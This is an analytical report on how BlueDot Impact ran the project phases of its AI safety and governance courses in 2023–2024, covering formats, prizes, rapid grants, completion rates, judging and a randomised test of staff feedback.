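# BlueDot Impact's course projects in 2024: the four-week project phase, its prizes and the summer hackathon

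## BlueDot's courses and their first project phases in 2023

BlueDot Impact is a British nonprofit that runs free online courses on the risks of powerful new technologies, especially artificial intelligence. It started in Cambridge in August 2022 and later moved to London. Its founders had already run earlier rounds of an AI safety course at Cambridge Effective Altruism, the local branch of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and they brought the course to BlueDot. In early 2024, BlueDot said that more than 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022, and estimated that over 100 local groups around the world were teaching from its reading lists. In mid-2024 it described itself as a team of five.

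BlueDot Impact ran its two main courses under the name AI Safety Fundamentals. The alignment course covers the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The governance course covers laws, standards and international agreements that might limit the dangers of AI. In 2023 and 2024, both courses ended with a few weeks in which participants worked on their own projects. In 2024, BlueDot also had the projects judged and gave small cash prizes to the best. As of 2026, BlueDot instead runs technical projects as a separate 25-hour course, and on its governance course it mentions a project only as one thing a graduate might do next.

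Most of the evidence on how the projects went comes from BlueDot's own blog posts and reviews. The staff who wrote them are often blunt about what went wrong, but they were evaluating their own work and chose what to count.

### How a course works

BlueDot runs each course several times. Each run, called a course round, is named after the month it starts. A round begins with a learning phase of seven or eight weeks, which consists of set readings, exercises and a weekly discussion. It ends with a project phase, also called the project sprint, which normally lasts four weeks.

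Applicants fill in an online form and, if accepted, say when they are free. BlueDot then puts them in a cohort, a small group that meets weekly by video call at a time that suits its members, including evenings and weekends. According to the 2024 application page, *AI Governance Course*, each participant joins about five others; BlueDot gives the general range for a cohort as five to eight. A facilitator who knows the field leads the discussion. Participants pay only if they choose to at the end. Philanthropic donors covered the roughly £600 that each place on the governance course cost BlueDot.

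During the learning phase in 2024, participants in the governance course typically spent two to three hours a week alone on readings and exercises, then two hours in a live session. The sessions follow a plan of set activities. Simon Mylius, an engineering team leader who took the alignment course in spring 2024, recalled groups role-playing responses to scenarios and trying to elicit particular behaviours from language models.

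BlueDot values the cohort partly because participants are more likely to do the reading when they have to discuss it on a set day. A project has no weekly deadlines unless the organisers set them, and without them a busy person with a job can put the work off until the month is over. This seems to have caused much of the trouble in 2023.

### Why add a project?

In *Announcing the AI Governance Project Phase*, Luke Drago (2024) argued for projects on roughly the grounds that the core curriculum's eight weeks of reading and discussion give participants a broad overview of the field but little to show for it. A project lets them become expert in one narrow part of the subject and finish with a tangible product.

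The idea of ending the course with a project is older than BlueDot. The 2022 curriculum, compiled by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, ended with one under the heading "Week 8 (four weeks later)". Participants were to spend at least ten hours on it over those four weeks and then present it informally to their cohort, which required little of the organisers. Yet Adam Jones (2024), in *How to do an excellent AI alignment project*, describes the early 2023 alignment round as the first with projects, and BlueDot Impact adds that before then people did the learning phase "and that was it". This can't be quite right. Perhaps Jones means that early 2023 was the first time BlueDot, as a new organisation, tried to run projects as a proper phase of the course.

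Ngo suggested three overlapping types of work. Participants could build technical skill, such as by training a neural network on a standard dataset or reproducing the method of a published paper. They could distil existing ideas by summarising or criticising a reading, reviewing the literature on a disputed question, or writing down forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. Or they could explore something new, such as an undiscovered quirk in a language model's behaviour. The suggestions for building technical skill also included writing a career plan focused on the most important skills to acquire and how to acquire them. This was a slightly odd fit, because Ngo meant the exercise to take people beyond reading and discussing other people's ideas.

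### The early 2023 alignment round

BlueDot Impact advertised its first alignment round of 2023 as eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week "capstone project". Both parts would take around four hours a week, or about 16 hours in total for the project. It mainly wanted people who could go on to technical research, such as software engineers and students of mathematics, computer science or physics, but expected a quarter to a half of the participants to come from other backgrounds.

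The brief for the capstone was loose. Participants could use it to pull together their views on the field and consider how to act on them, or to start gaining skills and experience for their next career step. Mitchell Reynolds, who had taken the course in 2021 and led a cohort in this round as a paid facilitator, calls the project "self-guided" in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*.

The project phase went badly in early 2023. Only 17% of participants submitted a project, according to Jones (2024) in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*. Attendance on these courses falls as the weeks go by, so some participants had probably stopped attending before the projects began. The figure therefore reflects the length of the course as well as the appeal of the project.

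Few of the submitted projects were excellent, and the projects as a group leaned towards things like career planning. Jones blames the organisers' poor execution for the lack of excellent work. BlueDot Impact called the project phase of that round "totally unstructured and not helpful". It never published the projects. It had not asked the participants for permission and had no plans to do so, in part because it thought even the few good ones would confuse later participants about what it now wanted.

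### Research instead of career plans

BlueDot Impact now wanted people to actually do research "because skill transfer is hard". Skill transfer means applying an ability practised on one task to a different task. If little carries over, a month spent on a career plan makes someone better at writing career plans, so a person who hopes to do alignment research should practise alignment research.

This is very plausible as a claim about research skill. Someone who only writes a plan never has to narrow a question to fit the time available, or decide what to do when an experiment gives a baffling result. Trying the work can also answer some of the questions that a plan is supposed to answer. A software engineer who spends four weeks probing the inside of a neural network and hates it has learned something about their career that would have been hard to learn by thinking. Jones had also seen participants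 spend most of their project time planning and reading about what to do, and thought that the better projects came from people who started with something narrow and improved it.

But a career plan was never meant to teach research. A civil servant deciding whether to leave a secure job might well get more from ten hours spent finding out which organisations hire and what they look for than from ten hours spent summarising a paper. The argument that skills transfer poorly also creates a problem for BlueDot's own alternative. A 16-hour project with a friendly cohort is very different from a research job, so if skills transfer that poorly, the project won't teach much research either. BlueDot's argument requires skills to transfer poorly from planning to research but fairly well from a small piece of research to a large one. That may well be true, since the second pair of tasks is much more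 alike, but BlueDot offers no evidence for it.

The projects in the early 2023 round leaned towards career planning, but the phase was also disorganised, so we can't tell how much the subject matter contributed to the poor result. I think a better reason for the change would be that research produces something other people can read, use and judge. I would consider this the decisive reason if BlueDot had mentioned it.

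 Drago came close to saying so in 2024, with the point about a tangible product.

### The August 2023 governance round

BlueDot next tried a project phase on its governance course. It announced a 12-week round from July to September 2023, with eight weeks of study and four of project work, and later called it the August 2023 round. BlueDot expected participants to spend about five hours a week on it: up to two hours of reading, an hour and a half of discussion and an hour of Q&A with an expert. The round was meant for people with policy experience, technical people who wanted to use their knowledge in governance, and students or others early in their careers.

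The wording of the project brief had hardly changed. Participants could again pull together their views and think about how to act on them. The brief now also suggested that they build up knowledge or produce short writing samples, which policy employers often ask applicants to send. This encouraged participants to produce a finished document that a stranger might read.

The organisation of the phase seems to have changed. The syllabus in Reynolds's *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* devotes week 8 to careers, with 75 minutes of reading on subjects such as US and European AI policy jobs. It then moves to a "project track" on field-building, which means recruiting and organising people to work on a subject. The track's readings took 45 minutes in week 9, on what a field is and how public health became one, and an hour in week 10, on the history of AI and of efforts to govern it. BlueDot Impact's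 *AI Governance (2023)*, an archived outline of the course, also puts projects straight after career advice. By spring 2024, BlueDot was promising participants "minimal readings" during the project phase so that they could spend the time on their own work.

Jones says that BlueDot applied the lessons of early 2023 to this round and got many more good projects as a result. BlueDot published several of them. In April 2024, when alignment participants asked for examples of past work, Jones had only governance projects to show them.

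It is hard to say how much credit the new format deserves. Jones's review compares submission rates only for alignment rounds, so the claim of improvement rests on BlueDot's impression of quality. The two courses also attract different people and call for different work. Someone with policy experience can write a decent short paper in four weeks of evenings, whereas a newcomer to machine learning may spend that time getting the code to run. The governance participants might have produced better projects even with the old format.

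A few accounts suggest what the better version offered. One student quoted by BlueDot Impact met someone from another cohort on the course's Slack workspace during the project weeks, and the two decided to do a project together and keep collaborating on governance research. BlueDot also reports "significant collaboration and high-quality project work" on a pilot course about pandemics it ran for about 100 medical, public health and biology professionals in October 2023. It told applicants to the 2024 governance course that top projects had led people to policy teams in national governments, or had directly influenced policy. That claim deserves some caution, because BlueDot named no project or policy and made the claim on a page meant to attract applicants.

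### What the project phase was for

By spring 2024 BlueDot had settled on a list of aims. Jones gave it to alignment participants in April, and Drago gave governance participants almost the same wording in May. The project phase would enable a participant to:

- apply the knowledge gained in the learning phase
- develop a portfolio that helps them get new opportunities
- make a "genuinely valuable contribution to the field"
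- take their next steps in AI safety or AI governance

Both lists also include having fun.

A project can serve some of these aims and not others. A careful summary of a well-known paper is a good way to apply what one has learned, and may impress an employer, but it adds little to the field because the paper is already available. A career plan mostly helps the participant with next steps. It does little for a portfolio and nothing for the field, which helps explain why Drago discouraged governance participants from making one their project.

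The four aims also differ in how easy they are to check. A judge can see from a submission whether its author has understood the course, and almost any public piece of work can go in a portfolio, though it may not lead to any opportunities. To know whether a project led to a next step, BlueDot would have to follow its graduates for months and then ask what they would have done without the project. Contributing to the field is the most demanding aim because other people have to find the work useful, and BlueDot was asking this of people who had mostly first met the subject two months earlier and had perhaps 16 hours to work on a project.

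## The March 2024 alignment round: format, prizes, grants and results

BlueDot Impact ran its next alignment round in March 2024. As in the 2023 capstone, the project took four hours a week for four weeks, but BlueDot gave participants specific tasks at almost every stage and offered prizes and money for expenses. It also moved participants into new cohorts for the project, a decision it soon regretted.

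### The four weeks

Participants came to session 7, the last of the learning phase, with a project idea. They split into pairs, read each other's plans in silence for seven minutes, then spent seven minutes on how to improve each one. After a break they did much the same with their career plans. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, the facilitators' script, allots 40 minutes to the projects and 30 to the careers. So career planning remained in the course but no longer took up the project weeks.

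A week without a session followed. Participants filled in a form about their projects, which BlueDot used to match them with people working on similar things. Participants also ran "rapid tests", which are quick checks on whether an idea can work. Anyone whose test turned up a serious obstacle could still switch projects, but Jones strongly discouraged big changes after session 9. An obstacle that appeared that late, after the tests had gone well, was probably interesting enough to write about.

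Sessions 8 to 11 lasted between 30 minutes and an hour, at most about half as long as the earlier ones, because most of the work now happened outside them. In session 8 each participant had seven to ten minutes alone with the facilitator to talk through the project and the test results. Sessions 9 and 10 were half-hour check-ins in which participants reported whether they had met the previous week's goal, discussed their projects in pairs and wrote down a goal for the next week. Jones wanted them to have a minimal working version by week 10 so that others could criticise it. In session 11 participants spent 15 minutes with a partner's public product and then explained where it had confused them.

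The public product could be the project itself, or a blog post or video explaining it, and participants could publish it under a pseudonym. After submissions, the round closed with an online event where BlueDot announced the prizes. BlueDot had suggested that participants prepare a three-to-five-minute talk for small groups at this event, but then dropped the groups because they would be hard to run well on Zoom. Jones (2024) admits in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that some participants had already prepared talks they never gave.

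### Keeping the project small

Jones's main advice was to write down a single deliverable and ask whether it could be simpler. His example was a project on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable AI model learns from a weaker model's error-prone answers and ends up better at the task than the weaker model. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which would put them in the weaker model's position.

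A participant might want to know how well this works on different types of task. Jones suggested starting with one task and two freely available models, one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and one with 70 billion. The participant has the small model answer a set of questions, trains the large model on those answers, and checks whether the large one then does better than the small one. Jones advised considering more tasks, more models or changes to the training method only after this worked. Someone who ran out of time after the first step would still have a result to write up.

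According to Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, facilitators often found BlueDot's list of suggested project ideas too ambitious, particularly for people new to the field. Projects overran, which may have put some participants off.

Some of the project ideas on BlueDot Impact's online list are large for a four-week project. One is to recruit volunteers, give half of them an AI system and the other half only ordinary tools such as Google, and compare how well they write phishing emails. Another is to build an open-source tool that filters the inputs and outputs of AI models, and try to convince companies to use it in their products, which could take a professional software team months. BlueDot Impact tells participants to adapt the ideas to their own skills and marks a few as difficult, but newcomers will find it hard to judge which parts of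 an idea to leave out.

### Prizes

BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment project prize categories* lists seven prizes, including runners-up, worth £1,150 in total. *October 2024 AI Alignment project prize categories* (Jones, 2024) lists only four categories, worth £800.

| Category | March 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation building | £200, runner-up £50 | – |
| Interactive deliverable | £200, runner-up £50 | £100, runner-up £50 |
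| AI governance | £200, runner-up £50 | £200, runner-up £50 |
| Education, outreach or community building | £100 | £100, runner-up £50 |
| Scalable oversight | £100 | (within technical research) |
| Interpretability | £100 | (within technical research) |
| Forecasting, risk analysis or strategy | £100 | – |
| Technical research | – | £200, runner-up £50 |
| Total | £1,150 | £800 |

The only two technical research categories in March were scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check) and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network). Together they carried £200, less than the £250 for organisation building alone, which is a strange balance for a course on technical alignment. Some technical projects, such as one on making models robust to malicious inputs, had no obvious category. October's single technical research prize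 solved this and raised the technical share of the prize money from about a sixth to almost a third.

In March, BlueDot's organisation-building prize was for someone who had a clear account of how a new organisation would do good, or of how to change an existing one's strategy, and who had already taken concrete steps towards it. The strategy prize required new insight, not just a summary of existing knowledge. The governance prize, whose description stayed the same in October, was for real progress on a particular intervention, through research, building a tool or planning its implementation in detail. The interactive prize focused more on communication and was for a game, website or simulation that let people explore the project's results. In October BlueDot also asked for clear, accessible writing in the technical category.

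BlueDot gave three purposes for the March prizes: to celebrate achievement, to highlight exceptional work and to encourage people to work on important parts of problems. The prizes could do little for the third purpose, because BlueDot published the prize list after reading the project forms, by which time participants had chosen their topics. At most, the prizes could influence the form of the work, for example by leading someone to turn results into an interactive website.

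The sums were also small. A £200 prize for the minimum 16 hours of work comes to £12.50 an hour, and the whole March budget was less than the cost of two places on the governance course. For most participants, a win on their CV was probably worth more than the money.

BlueDot reserved the right to change the criteria and made every award at its discretion. It used that discretion to name Mylius's *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* a runner-up for the strategy prize, although the prize list had no runner-up prize in that category. BlueDot also planned to give books on AI safety to a few other projects it liked. Late submissions could not win anything, a rule BlueDot settled only after participants asked about it.

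The governance course had its own prizes, which Drago promised to participants in the April 2024 round without naming amounts. Three projects won the "Outstanding Governance Project" prize, including Cucerzan's *Template for modular AI law* (2024). Abecassis's *Race to AGI* (2024), a board game, won the prize for best interactive deliverable.

### Rapid grants

Some participants needed computing power or software they couldn't afford, and several asked BlueDot for help, so it offered rapid grants. Under the terms in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, a participant or facilitator sent in a short proposal, waited for BlueDot to approve specific costs, spent the money and then claimed it back. BlueDot would pay for things like rented computing power, paywalled papers, moderate travel or recruiting subjects for an experiment. It would not usually pay for laptops, meals, childcare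 or the participant's own time.

The grants ranged from £50 to £2,000, with a median of £200. BlueDot approved 93% of applications, though it sometimes gave more or less than the applicant had asked for. Decisions took 7.2 hours on average, and the slowest took 31 hours, over a bank holiday weekend. Jones expected the scheme to cost about £2,250 in total, including up to £250 for staff and contractor time. He does not give the number of grants, but a 93% approval rate implies at least 14 applications, and the remaining £2,000 would cover ten grants of the median size, so the scheme probably served a dozen or two people.

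The grants supported two prize winners and several other high-quality projects. Most applicants told BlueDot that without a grant they would drop the project or do a much more limited version. Their answers should be discounted a little because they were asking for money, but they had little to gain by exaggerating, since the sums were small and BlueDot paid only against receipts.

One participant benefited from the grant scheme without applying. They wanted to run some open-source models and feared it would cost thousands. The scheme prompted them to work out the cost, which came to about £10, and they paid it themselves. BlueDot judged that they would otherwise have done a less useful project. For some participants, then, the obstacle was not knowing the price. Jones had already tried to address this in the project guidance by pointing out that people could rent a powerful graphics card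 for about $0.50 an hour.

The scheme has since grown much larger. BlueDot at first used it mostly for computing costs on technical projects, and later reported a batch of 77 grants worth just over $50,000 in total. By late 2026, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, it had awarded $4.3 million across 1,362 grants, or about $3,200 each. The maximum is now $20,000, decisions take around five days, and the money can pay for living costs and time. Applicants no longer need to have taken a course, according to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, but under the rapid grants rules members of BlueDot's community are still more likely to get a grant.

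### How many people finished?

In the March 2024 round, 74% of participants attended the last learning session, 54% attended the first project session and 39% attended the last project session. Thirty-six percent submitted a project, and Jones expected late entries to raise that by one to three percentage points. Judges rated 42% of the submissions high-quality, so about 15% of participants submitted a project with that rating.

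*Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) defines a high-quality project as new work that is well communicated, directly relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to other people. PhD students were the most likely to produce one, at 27%, while postdocs and professors were the least likely, at 6%. Lack of time seems a likelier explanation for the gap than lack of ability. Jones notes that PhD students have flexible schedules, and some of the strongest applicants said they saw no need for a project because they already did similar work in their jobs.

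The submission rate had more than doubled from 17% in early 2023, partly because many more people were still on the course when the projects began. BlueDot's best estimate is that 44% of participants attended the last learning session in 2023, and about 39 people submitted a project for every 100 who attended it. If the same ratio had held in March 2024, the submission rate would have been about 29%. The better learning phase therefore accounts for roughly 12 of the 19 percentage points of improvement, and BlueDot's changes to the project phase for about seven. This split is a little uncertain because some applicants told BlueDot they were excited about the projects, and that may have kept them coming in the earlier weeks.

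Attendance at the project sessions is a poor measure of how many people were working on projects. Some participants met one-to-one with their facilitator instead, and others skipped sessions to work on their projects.

### The comparison with open online courses

Jones compares these results with those of open online courses, where he puts typical completion rates at 2–15% for eight-week courses and 1–8% for twelve-week ones. BlueDot's 36% is well above both ranges, but its participants had to apply and be selected. Anyone can enrol on an open course with a click, and many do so with no firm intention of taking it.

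*Massive Open Online Course Completion Rates Revisited* (Jordan, 2015) covers 221 open courses, with completion rates from 0.7% to 52.1% and a median of 12.6%. About half of the people who enrolled never showed up, and leaving them out would roughly double the median, to 25%. On BlueDot's March round, 93% of the people who confirmed a place attended their first session, so leaving out no-shows only raises the completion rate from 36% to about 39%. Jordan also cites an average completion rate of 22% among students who said they intended to finish. With these adjustments, BlueDot's completion rate is less than double the usual rate, rather than several times it.

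Some of the remaining differences favour BlueDot. Longer courses tend to have lower completion rates in Jordan's data, and BlueDot's lasted about three months. A project also takes more effort than the automatically graded tests at the end of many open courses. But the open courses in an earlier survey by Jordan averaged around 43,000 students, too many to provide a facilitator for every six. BlueDot's completion rate is good, but its course was small, selective and fairly expensive.

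BlueDot's application scores failed to predict which participants would do well. Of those it had rated "strong yes", 14% submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the other participants, a difference that could easily be chance. This doesn't show that selection made little difference, because the comparison leaves out rejected applicants and people who would never have applied.

University tutorials, which Jones also mentions, are a fairer comparison because they too are small groups of selected students. He puts their attendance at roughly 30–60%. Attendance in BlueDot's learning phase was higher than that, and attendance at its project sessions, at 39–54%, was about average. BlueDot's October 2023 pandemics course is an even closer comparison. The March round exceeded that course's rates of 62% attendance at the last learning session and 25% project submission.

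### The new cohorts

Attendance fell most between sessions 7 and 8, from 74% to 54%, after slipping only from 75% to 74% the week before. Jones concluded that "reshuffling cohorts was a mistake". Participants lost the people they knew, often their facilitator and sometimes their usual meeting time, after a week without sessions. One facilitator said the learning cohorts had formed a bond that would have kept people involved, and that the project cohorts were "much less engaged". The change also confused people and made extra work for BlueDot's staff.

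BlueDot put people with similar projects together so that they could give each other better feedback. But participants said the project sessions mostly gave them accountability, because they had to set a goal and then face the group a week later. Accountability works better among people who already know each other, so the new groups lost some of it for the sake of better feedback, which participants valued less.

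It is harder to say how much of the 20-point drop this explains. Participants were also switching from set readings to independent work, and some had probably only come for the readings. BlueDot gave certificates to people who had attended almost every learning session, whether or not they did a project, although it set this rule too late to influence anyone much. Guidance on projects also came late. Several participants asked about it before BlueDot had planned the phase properly, and some later couldn't find where to submit their work.

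BlueDot kept cohorts together by default in the April 2024 governance round, and early data suggested that more people continued into the project phase. It did the same on the June alignment course, and attendance at project sessions also rose, but it had changed several other things and Jones is unsure which changes helped. Some June participants, however, found their cohort's feedback less useful because the others were working in different areas and lacked the relevant expertise.

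## Summer 2024: the weekend hackathon, the revised project phase and its judges

In his July 2024 review of the March alignment round, Jones listed further ways to support participants during their projects, including co-working sessions, drop-in office hours "or possibly a hackathon". A hackathon would address the main weakness of the project phase, that people drifted away over several weeks of mostly solitary work. It would not have to involve less work, since two eight-hour days come to 16 hours, the same as four hours a week for four weeks.

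A weekend leaves little time for the rapid tests, changes of plan and rounds of criticism that BlueDot had built into the four-week project phase. Newcomers would probably struggle more than people who can already write code or policy papers quickly.

### What became of the hackathon

Jones's review of the June alignment round, which ran until October, describes weekly project sessions but no hackathon, so the event probably wasn't part of that round. It doesn't seem to have replaced the project phase of the August governance round either, because participants in that round, including Roberts, who won a prize, had four weeks for their projects. The hackathon may have been part of the April governance round. BlueDot dates Duus's *Safety Haven* (2024), which took first place in that round, to August 2024, but does not state how long Duus had to write it. None of these accounts confirms that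 BlueDot held the hackathon or gives its dates, hours, teams, support, judging, prizes, number of entries or BlueDot's assessment of it.

BlueDot ran several co-working events during the June alignment round, but few people signed up, and Jones decided not to repeat them without changing the format or the way BlueDot presented them. Co-working events offer company, but unlike a hackathon, which ends with something to show, they don't necessarily provide the goal that participants valued in their weekly sessions. This may be why so few signed up.

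BlueDot has also held hackathons outside its courses. Its *AI Safety Fieldbuilding Hackathon* was a one-day event in London for people who wanted to build software for the courses, fellowships and funding programmes that bring people into AI safety. Many of these programmes still do their administration by hand. Entrepreneurs First, a start-up investor, hosted the *AI Security Hackathon* with BlueDot and gave 30 "highly technical people" 12 hours to build something that would make AI safer and could also grow into a company. Neither event was meant to help course participants finish a first project.

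In October 2026, BlueDot Impact published *Can AI Help Humanity Make Better Decisions?*, a report by Joshua Landes and three colleagues on a weekend hackathon. The hackathon was about AI tools that help people make better decisions and coordinate with one another. Its brief was much narrower than the one for course projects in 2024, when participants could work on almost anything legal that they could connect to AI safety.

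### The June changes

BlueDot kept the basic structure of the project phase in its June 2024 alignment round but gave participants more help where people tended to get stuck.

BlueDot Impact kept cohorts together after the learning phase, hoping to avoid the confusion of March and let participants watch a range of projects develop. But as attendance fell, some cohorts became so small that BlueDot disbanded them, and their members had to join other groups or change their meeting time. BlueDot gave one cohort and its facilitator little warning and no option to carry on, which Jones thinks was probably a mistake.

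BlueDot also wrote a proposal template for people who didn't know how to begin, and a write-up template for people who had done the work but didn't know how to present it. BlueDot thought most of the March participants could have explained their achievements more clearly, so it updated the course's readings on writing, publicised the judging criteria earlier and gave participants more explicit instructions to review each other's work. Participants had already set weekly goals in March, and BlueDot now made the goals and the check-ins on them more explicit.

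Participants could now also look at alignment projects that the March graduates had finished. Examples probably help most with deciding how big a project should be, because advice to keep it small doesn't mean much to someone who has never seen a small project that judges liked.

The phase may also have been longer. BlueDot Impact describes the June project as lasting five weeks, and participants mentioned having 20 hours for it, compared with 16 in March. But the fifth week may just be the planning week, which March participants also had before their four weeks of sessions.

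### Better results, unclear causes

Half of the participants in the June round submitted a project, up from 36% in March. Judges rated 56% of the submissions high-quality, up from 42%. Overall, 28% of participants produced a high-quality project, nearly double the 15% in March. The higher submission rate and the higher ratings contributed about equally to that increase.

A better learning phase can't explain the rise in submissions this time. Attendance at the last learning session fell to 67%, from 74% in March (or 71%, according to Jones's later review). Jones suspects attendance fell because BlueDot had added a session on further safety techniques, making the course a week longer. About 75 people submitted a project for every 100 who attended the last learning session, up from about 49 in March. At the March ratio, only about 33% of the June participants would have submitted one.

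The extra week may explain some of this, because it gave half-committed people another chance to leave, and those who stayed would be more likely to finish whatever the project phase was like. But those departures can't explain why a larger share of all the original participants finished. Either the project phase had improved or the round had attracted people who were keener to do a project.

Jones thinks the changes to the project phase may have been responsible, but BlueDot made them all at once and for everyone, so comparing the two rounds can't separate the effect of a template from that of a familiar cohort. The participants may also have differed, because BlueDot had replaced all its advertisements since March and tried several advertising platforms.

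The rise in quality is less certain than the rise in submissions because BlueDot had also changed its judges, and a more generous panel would have rated more projects as high-quality even if the projects were no better. Jones's own impressions suggest a fairly modest improvement. He thought participants communicated slightly better in writing than in March, "but not by a lot". He saw more progress in research taste, the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, though he thought most people had only gone from poor to okay. He gave the proposal template much of the credit for that progress.

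### Twenty hours and a hidden deadline

Some participants and a facilitator thought 20 hours was too little for a substantive project. They also pointed out that several of BlueDot's suggested ideas would take a beginner longer than that. Facilitators had said much the same in March, so the templates and examples had not solved the problem.

Many participants had trouble with implementation and wanted more help with research engineering, which means writing and running the code for experiments. A cohort of beginners can keep a participant working but may not know why their model won't train. BlueDot Impact's later project course gives participants 25 hours, five more than before, and regular check-ins with an AI safety expert who can help diagnose such problems. This addresses both complaints, although five extra hours won't help much if the original idea was far too big.

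Some people also thought the weekly sessions left too little time for feedback. One participant suggested that BlueDot pair those who had made a lot of progress with those who had made little, so that the person with more to show could use more of the time.

Several participants and facilitators struggled to find the submission deadline. Jones accepts that this was BlueDot's mistake, and BlueDot has since put the date on the main course page and in the material for the final week. The mistake was odd because the phase relied so heavily on accountability. It could have led a few people to miss the deadline, which would make the 50% figure a little more impressive.

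### How the judges scored projects

BlueDot had previously judged projects itself or asked facilitators and other contacts to judge them. For the June round it advertised for judges on its website, LinkedIn and the course's Slack workspace. A few newsletters ran the advert, and the newsletter from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, brought in many applications. Applicants took a short work test in which they judged a project and wrote feedback on it. Successful applicants then scored the submissions, flagged possible prize winners and wrote feedback for the participants.

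Jones doubted that this saved much time in June, because staff first had to set up the job advert and adapt their hiring system. He expected it to save a lot of time in later rounds and to make it easier for BlueDot to run larger courses.

A work test is a sensible way to check whether someone can assess a project and give useful comments. It is a weaker check on whether two judges would give a project the same score, and Jones reports no figures on how closely the judges agreed.

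Judges scored each project from 1 to 5 on communication, relevance and research quality. BlueDot counted research quality twice, so the total could range from 4 to 20. A project with 5 for research quality, 4 for communication and 3 for relevance would get 10 + 4 + 3 = 17. A project with 3 for research quality, 5 for communication and 4 for relevance would get 6 + 5 + 4 = 15.

Communication and relevance together count as much as research quality, so very different projects can tie. Excellent research that nobody can follow and that has almost nothing to do with AI safety gets 12 points (5 for research quality, 1 for communication and 1 for relevance). A clear and highly relevant write-up of nearly worthless research also gets 12 (1, 5 and 5).

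Cases like these are a good reason not to award prizes by adding up points. In its guidance for the October 2024 round, BlueDot Impact told participants that it would use the scores "along with some more subjective judgement at the end". A project with 17 points could therefore lose to one with 16. This allowed BlueDot to reward qualities that the criteria missed, but participants couldn't tell from the published criteria exactly what would win.

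### Did feedback from staff help?

BlueDot ran a randomised experiment to find out whether it was worth having its central team comment on participants' project proposals. The team had time to review only about half of them anyway.

Staff randomly chose half of the proposals submitted before 29 August 2024 for review, using each one's randomly generated ID in Airtable, an online database. They reviewed 41 proposals and left 40 unreviewed. They excluded one more because they had given feedback on it at the participant's request before assigning it to a group.

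For each of the 41, staff commented in the participant's planning document, then wrote an overall comment on how to narrow the project and make it more original or useful. Participants in both groups still got feedback from their cohort and facilitator, so the experiment measured only what the staff's comments added.

| Measure | Staff feedback (41 proposals) | No staff feedback (40 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
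| Submitted a project | 78% | 85% |
| Average communication score | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Average relevance score | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Average research quality score | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Average total score | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| High-quality projects | 49% | 60% |

BlueDot found no statistically significant difference on any of these measures, which means differences of this size could easily arise by chance between two groups that got the same treatment.

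BlueDot describes the last measure as a share of submitted projects, but the percentages only correspond to whole numbers of projects if they are shares of all proposals (20 out of 41 and 24 out of 40). The shares of submitted projects would be about 63% and 71%. Both are above the 56% for the whole round, perhaps because people who sent in a proposal on time were better organised.

The average totals are only just above 12, the midpoint of the scale, yet well over half of these submissions were in the top group. A project probably didn't need outstanding scores to count as "high-quality".

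A null result from 81 proposals can rule out a large benefit from feedback but not a small one. In groups of about 40, the shares of high-quality projects must differ by more than 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The observed difference was 11 points, in favour of the participants who got no feedback from staff. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of feedback, the range reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of about 33 points to a rise of about 10. For the submission rate, it runs from a fall of about 24 points to a rise of about 10. Feedback could have raised that rate by at most 15 points, because 85% of the people who went without it submitted a project.

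BlueDot therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that it had expected at least a small positive effect and that there wasn't one, since the experiment may have been too small to detect it. BlueDot still reasonably concludes that it should either stop giving this feedback or change it substantially. Even at the hopeful end of the range, staff would have to review about ten proposals to get one more high-quality project, and reviewing them properly took a lot of work.

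BlueDot suggests three explanations but has tested none of them. Participants may already have been getting enough feedback from their cohorts and facilitators, or early criticism may have discouraged some of them. The third is that staff commented mainly on ideas, whereas a beginner's project often succeeds or fails on execution. This explanation fits best with what participants said about the round. Someone who can't get their code to run, or can't find four free hours that week, gains little from a comment on how original their plan is. Advice to narrow the project should have helped those short of time, but everyone had already read it in the project guidance.

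In the individual scores, projects that had staff feedback did better on communication and worse on research quality. The feedback may have led people to do smaller projects that were easier to explain but had less substance. These differences may well be noise too, and BlueDot would need a much larger sample to find out.

Jones concludes from the experiment that staff feedback didn't contribute to June's better results. The remaining possible explanations are the templates, the sample projects, the more explicit goals and peer reviews, and the stable cohorts. BlueDot could have tested the templates similarly, by giving them to half of the participants at first, though people in the same cohort might well have shared them.

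## The winning projects and what followed them

Simon Mylius was a runner-up for the strategy prize in the March 2024 alignment round. By 2026 he was leading a project at MIT that uses language models to classify reports of AI incidents, which is close to what he had proposed on the course. BlueDot hoped for roughly this path, in which someone new to the field does a small project, publishes it and goes on to work on the subject. It is hard to tell how much the course contributed to his later work.

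### Looking for the causes of AI incidents

Root cause analysis is a family of methods engineers use to trace an accident back to something they could have changed. If a machine with a missing safety guard injures a factory worker, investigators ask why the guard was missing and why nobody noticed. Mylius thought the same methods could stop AI incidents from recurring and help people decide which risks to tackle first. Because investigating incidents one by one is slow, he had a language model read incident reports and infer the likely causes. Researchers could then count the causes across many past incidents, and perhaps imagined future ones.

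The approach is limited mainly by what the reports contain. A news story about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice may quote the advice without describing how the company trained or tested the chatbot. A language model will usually produce a cause anyway, and if it gives the same wrong cause for hundreds of incidents, the error will look like a trend. Mylius recommended the approach only "with due consideration to its capabilities and shortcomings".

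### The AI Incident Tracker

Ten months after BlueDot published the project, Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described a tool for sorting the reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems were involved in harm. The tool sends each incident twice to Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The first time, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns the incident to categories from a list of AI risks compiled at MIT. The second time, it rates the severity of each harm on a scale that covers ten types, such as physical harm, financial loss and infringement of privacy.

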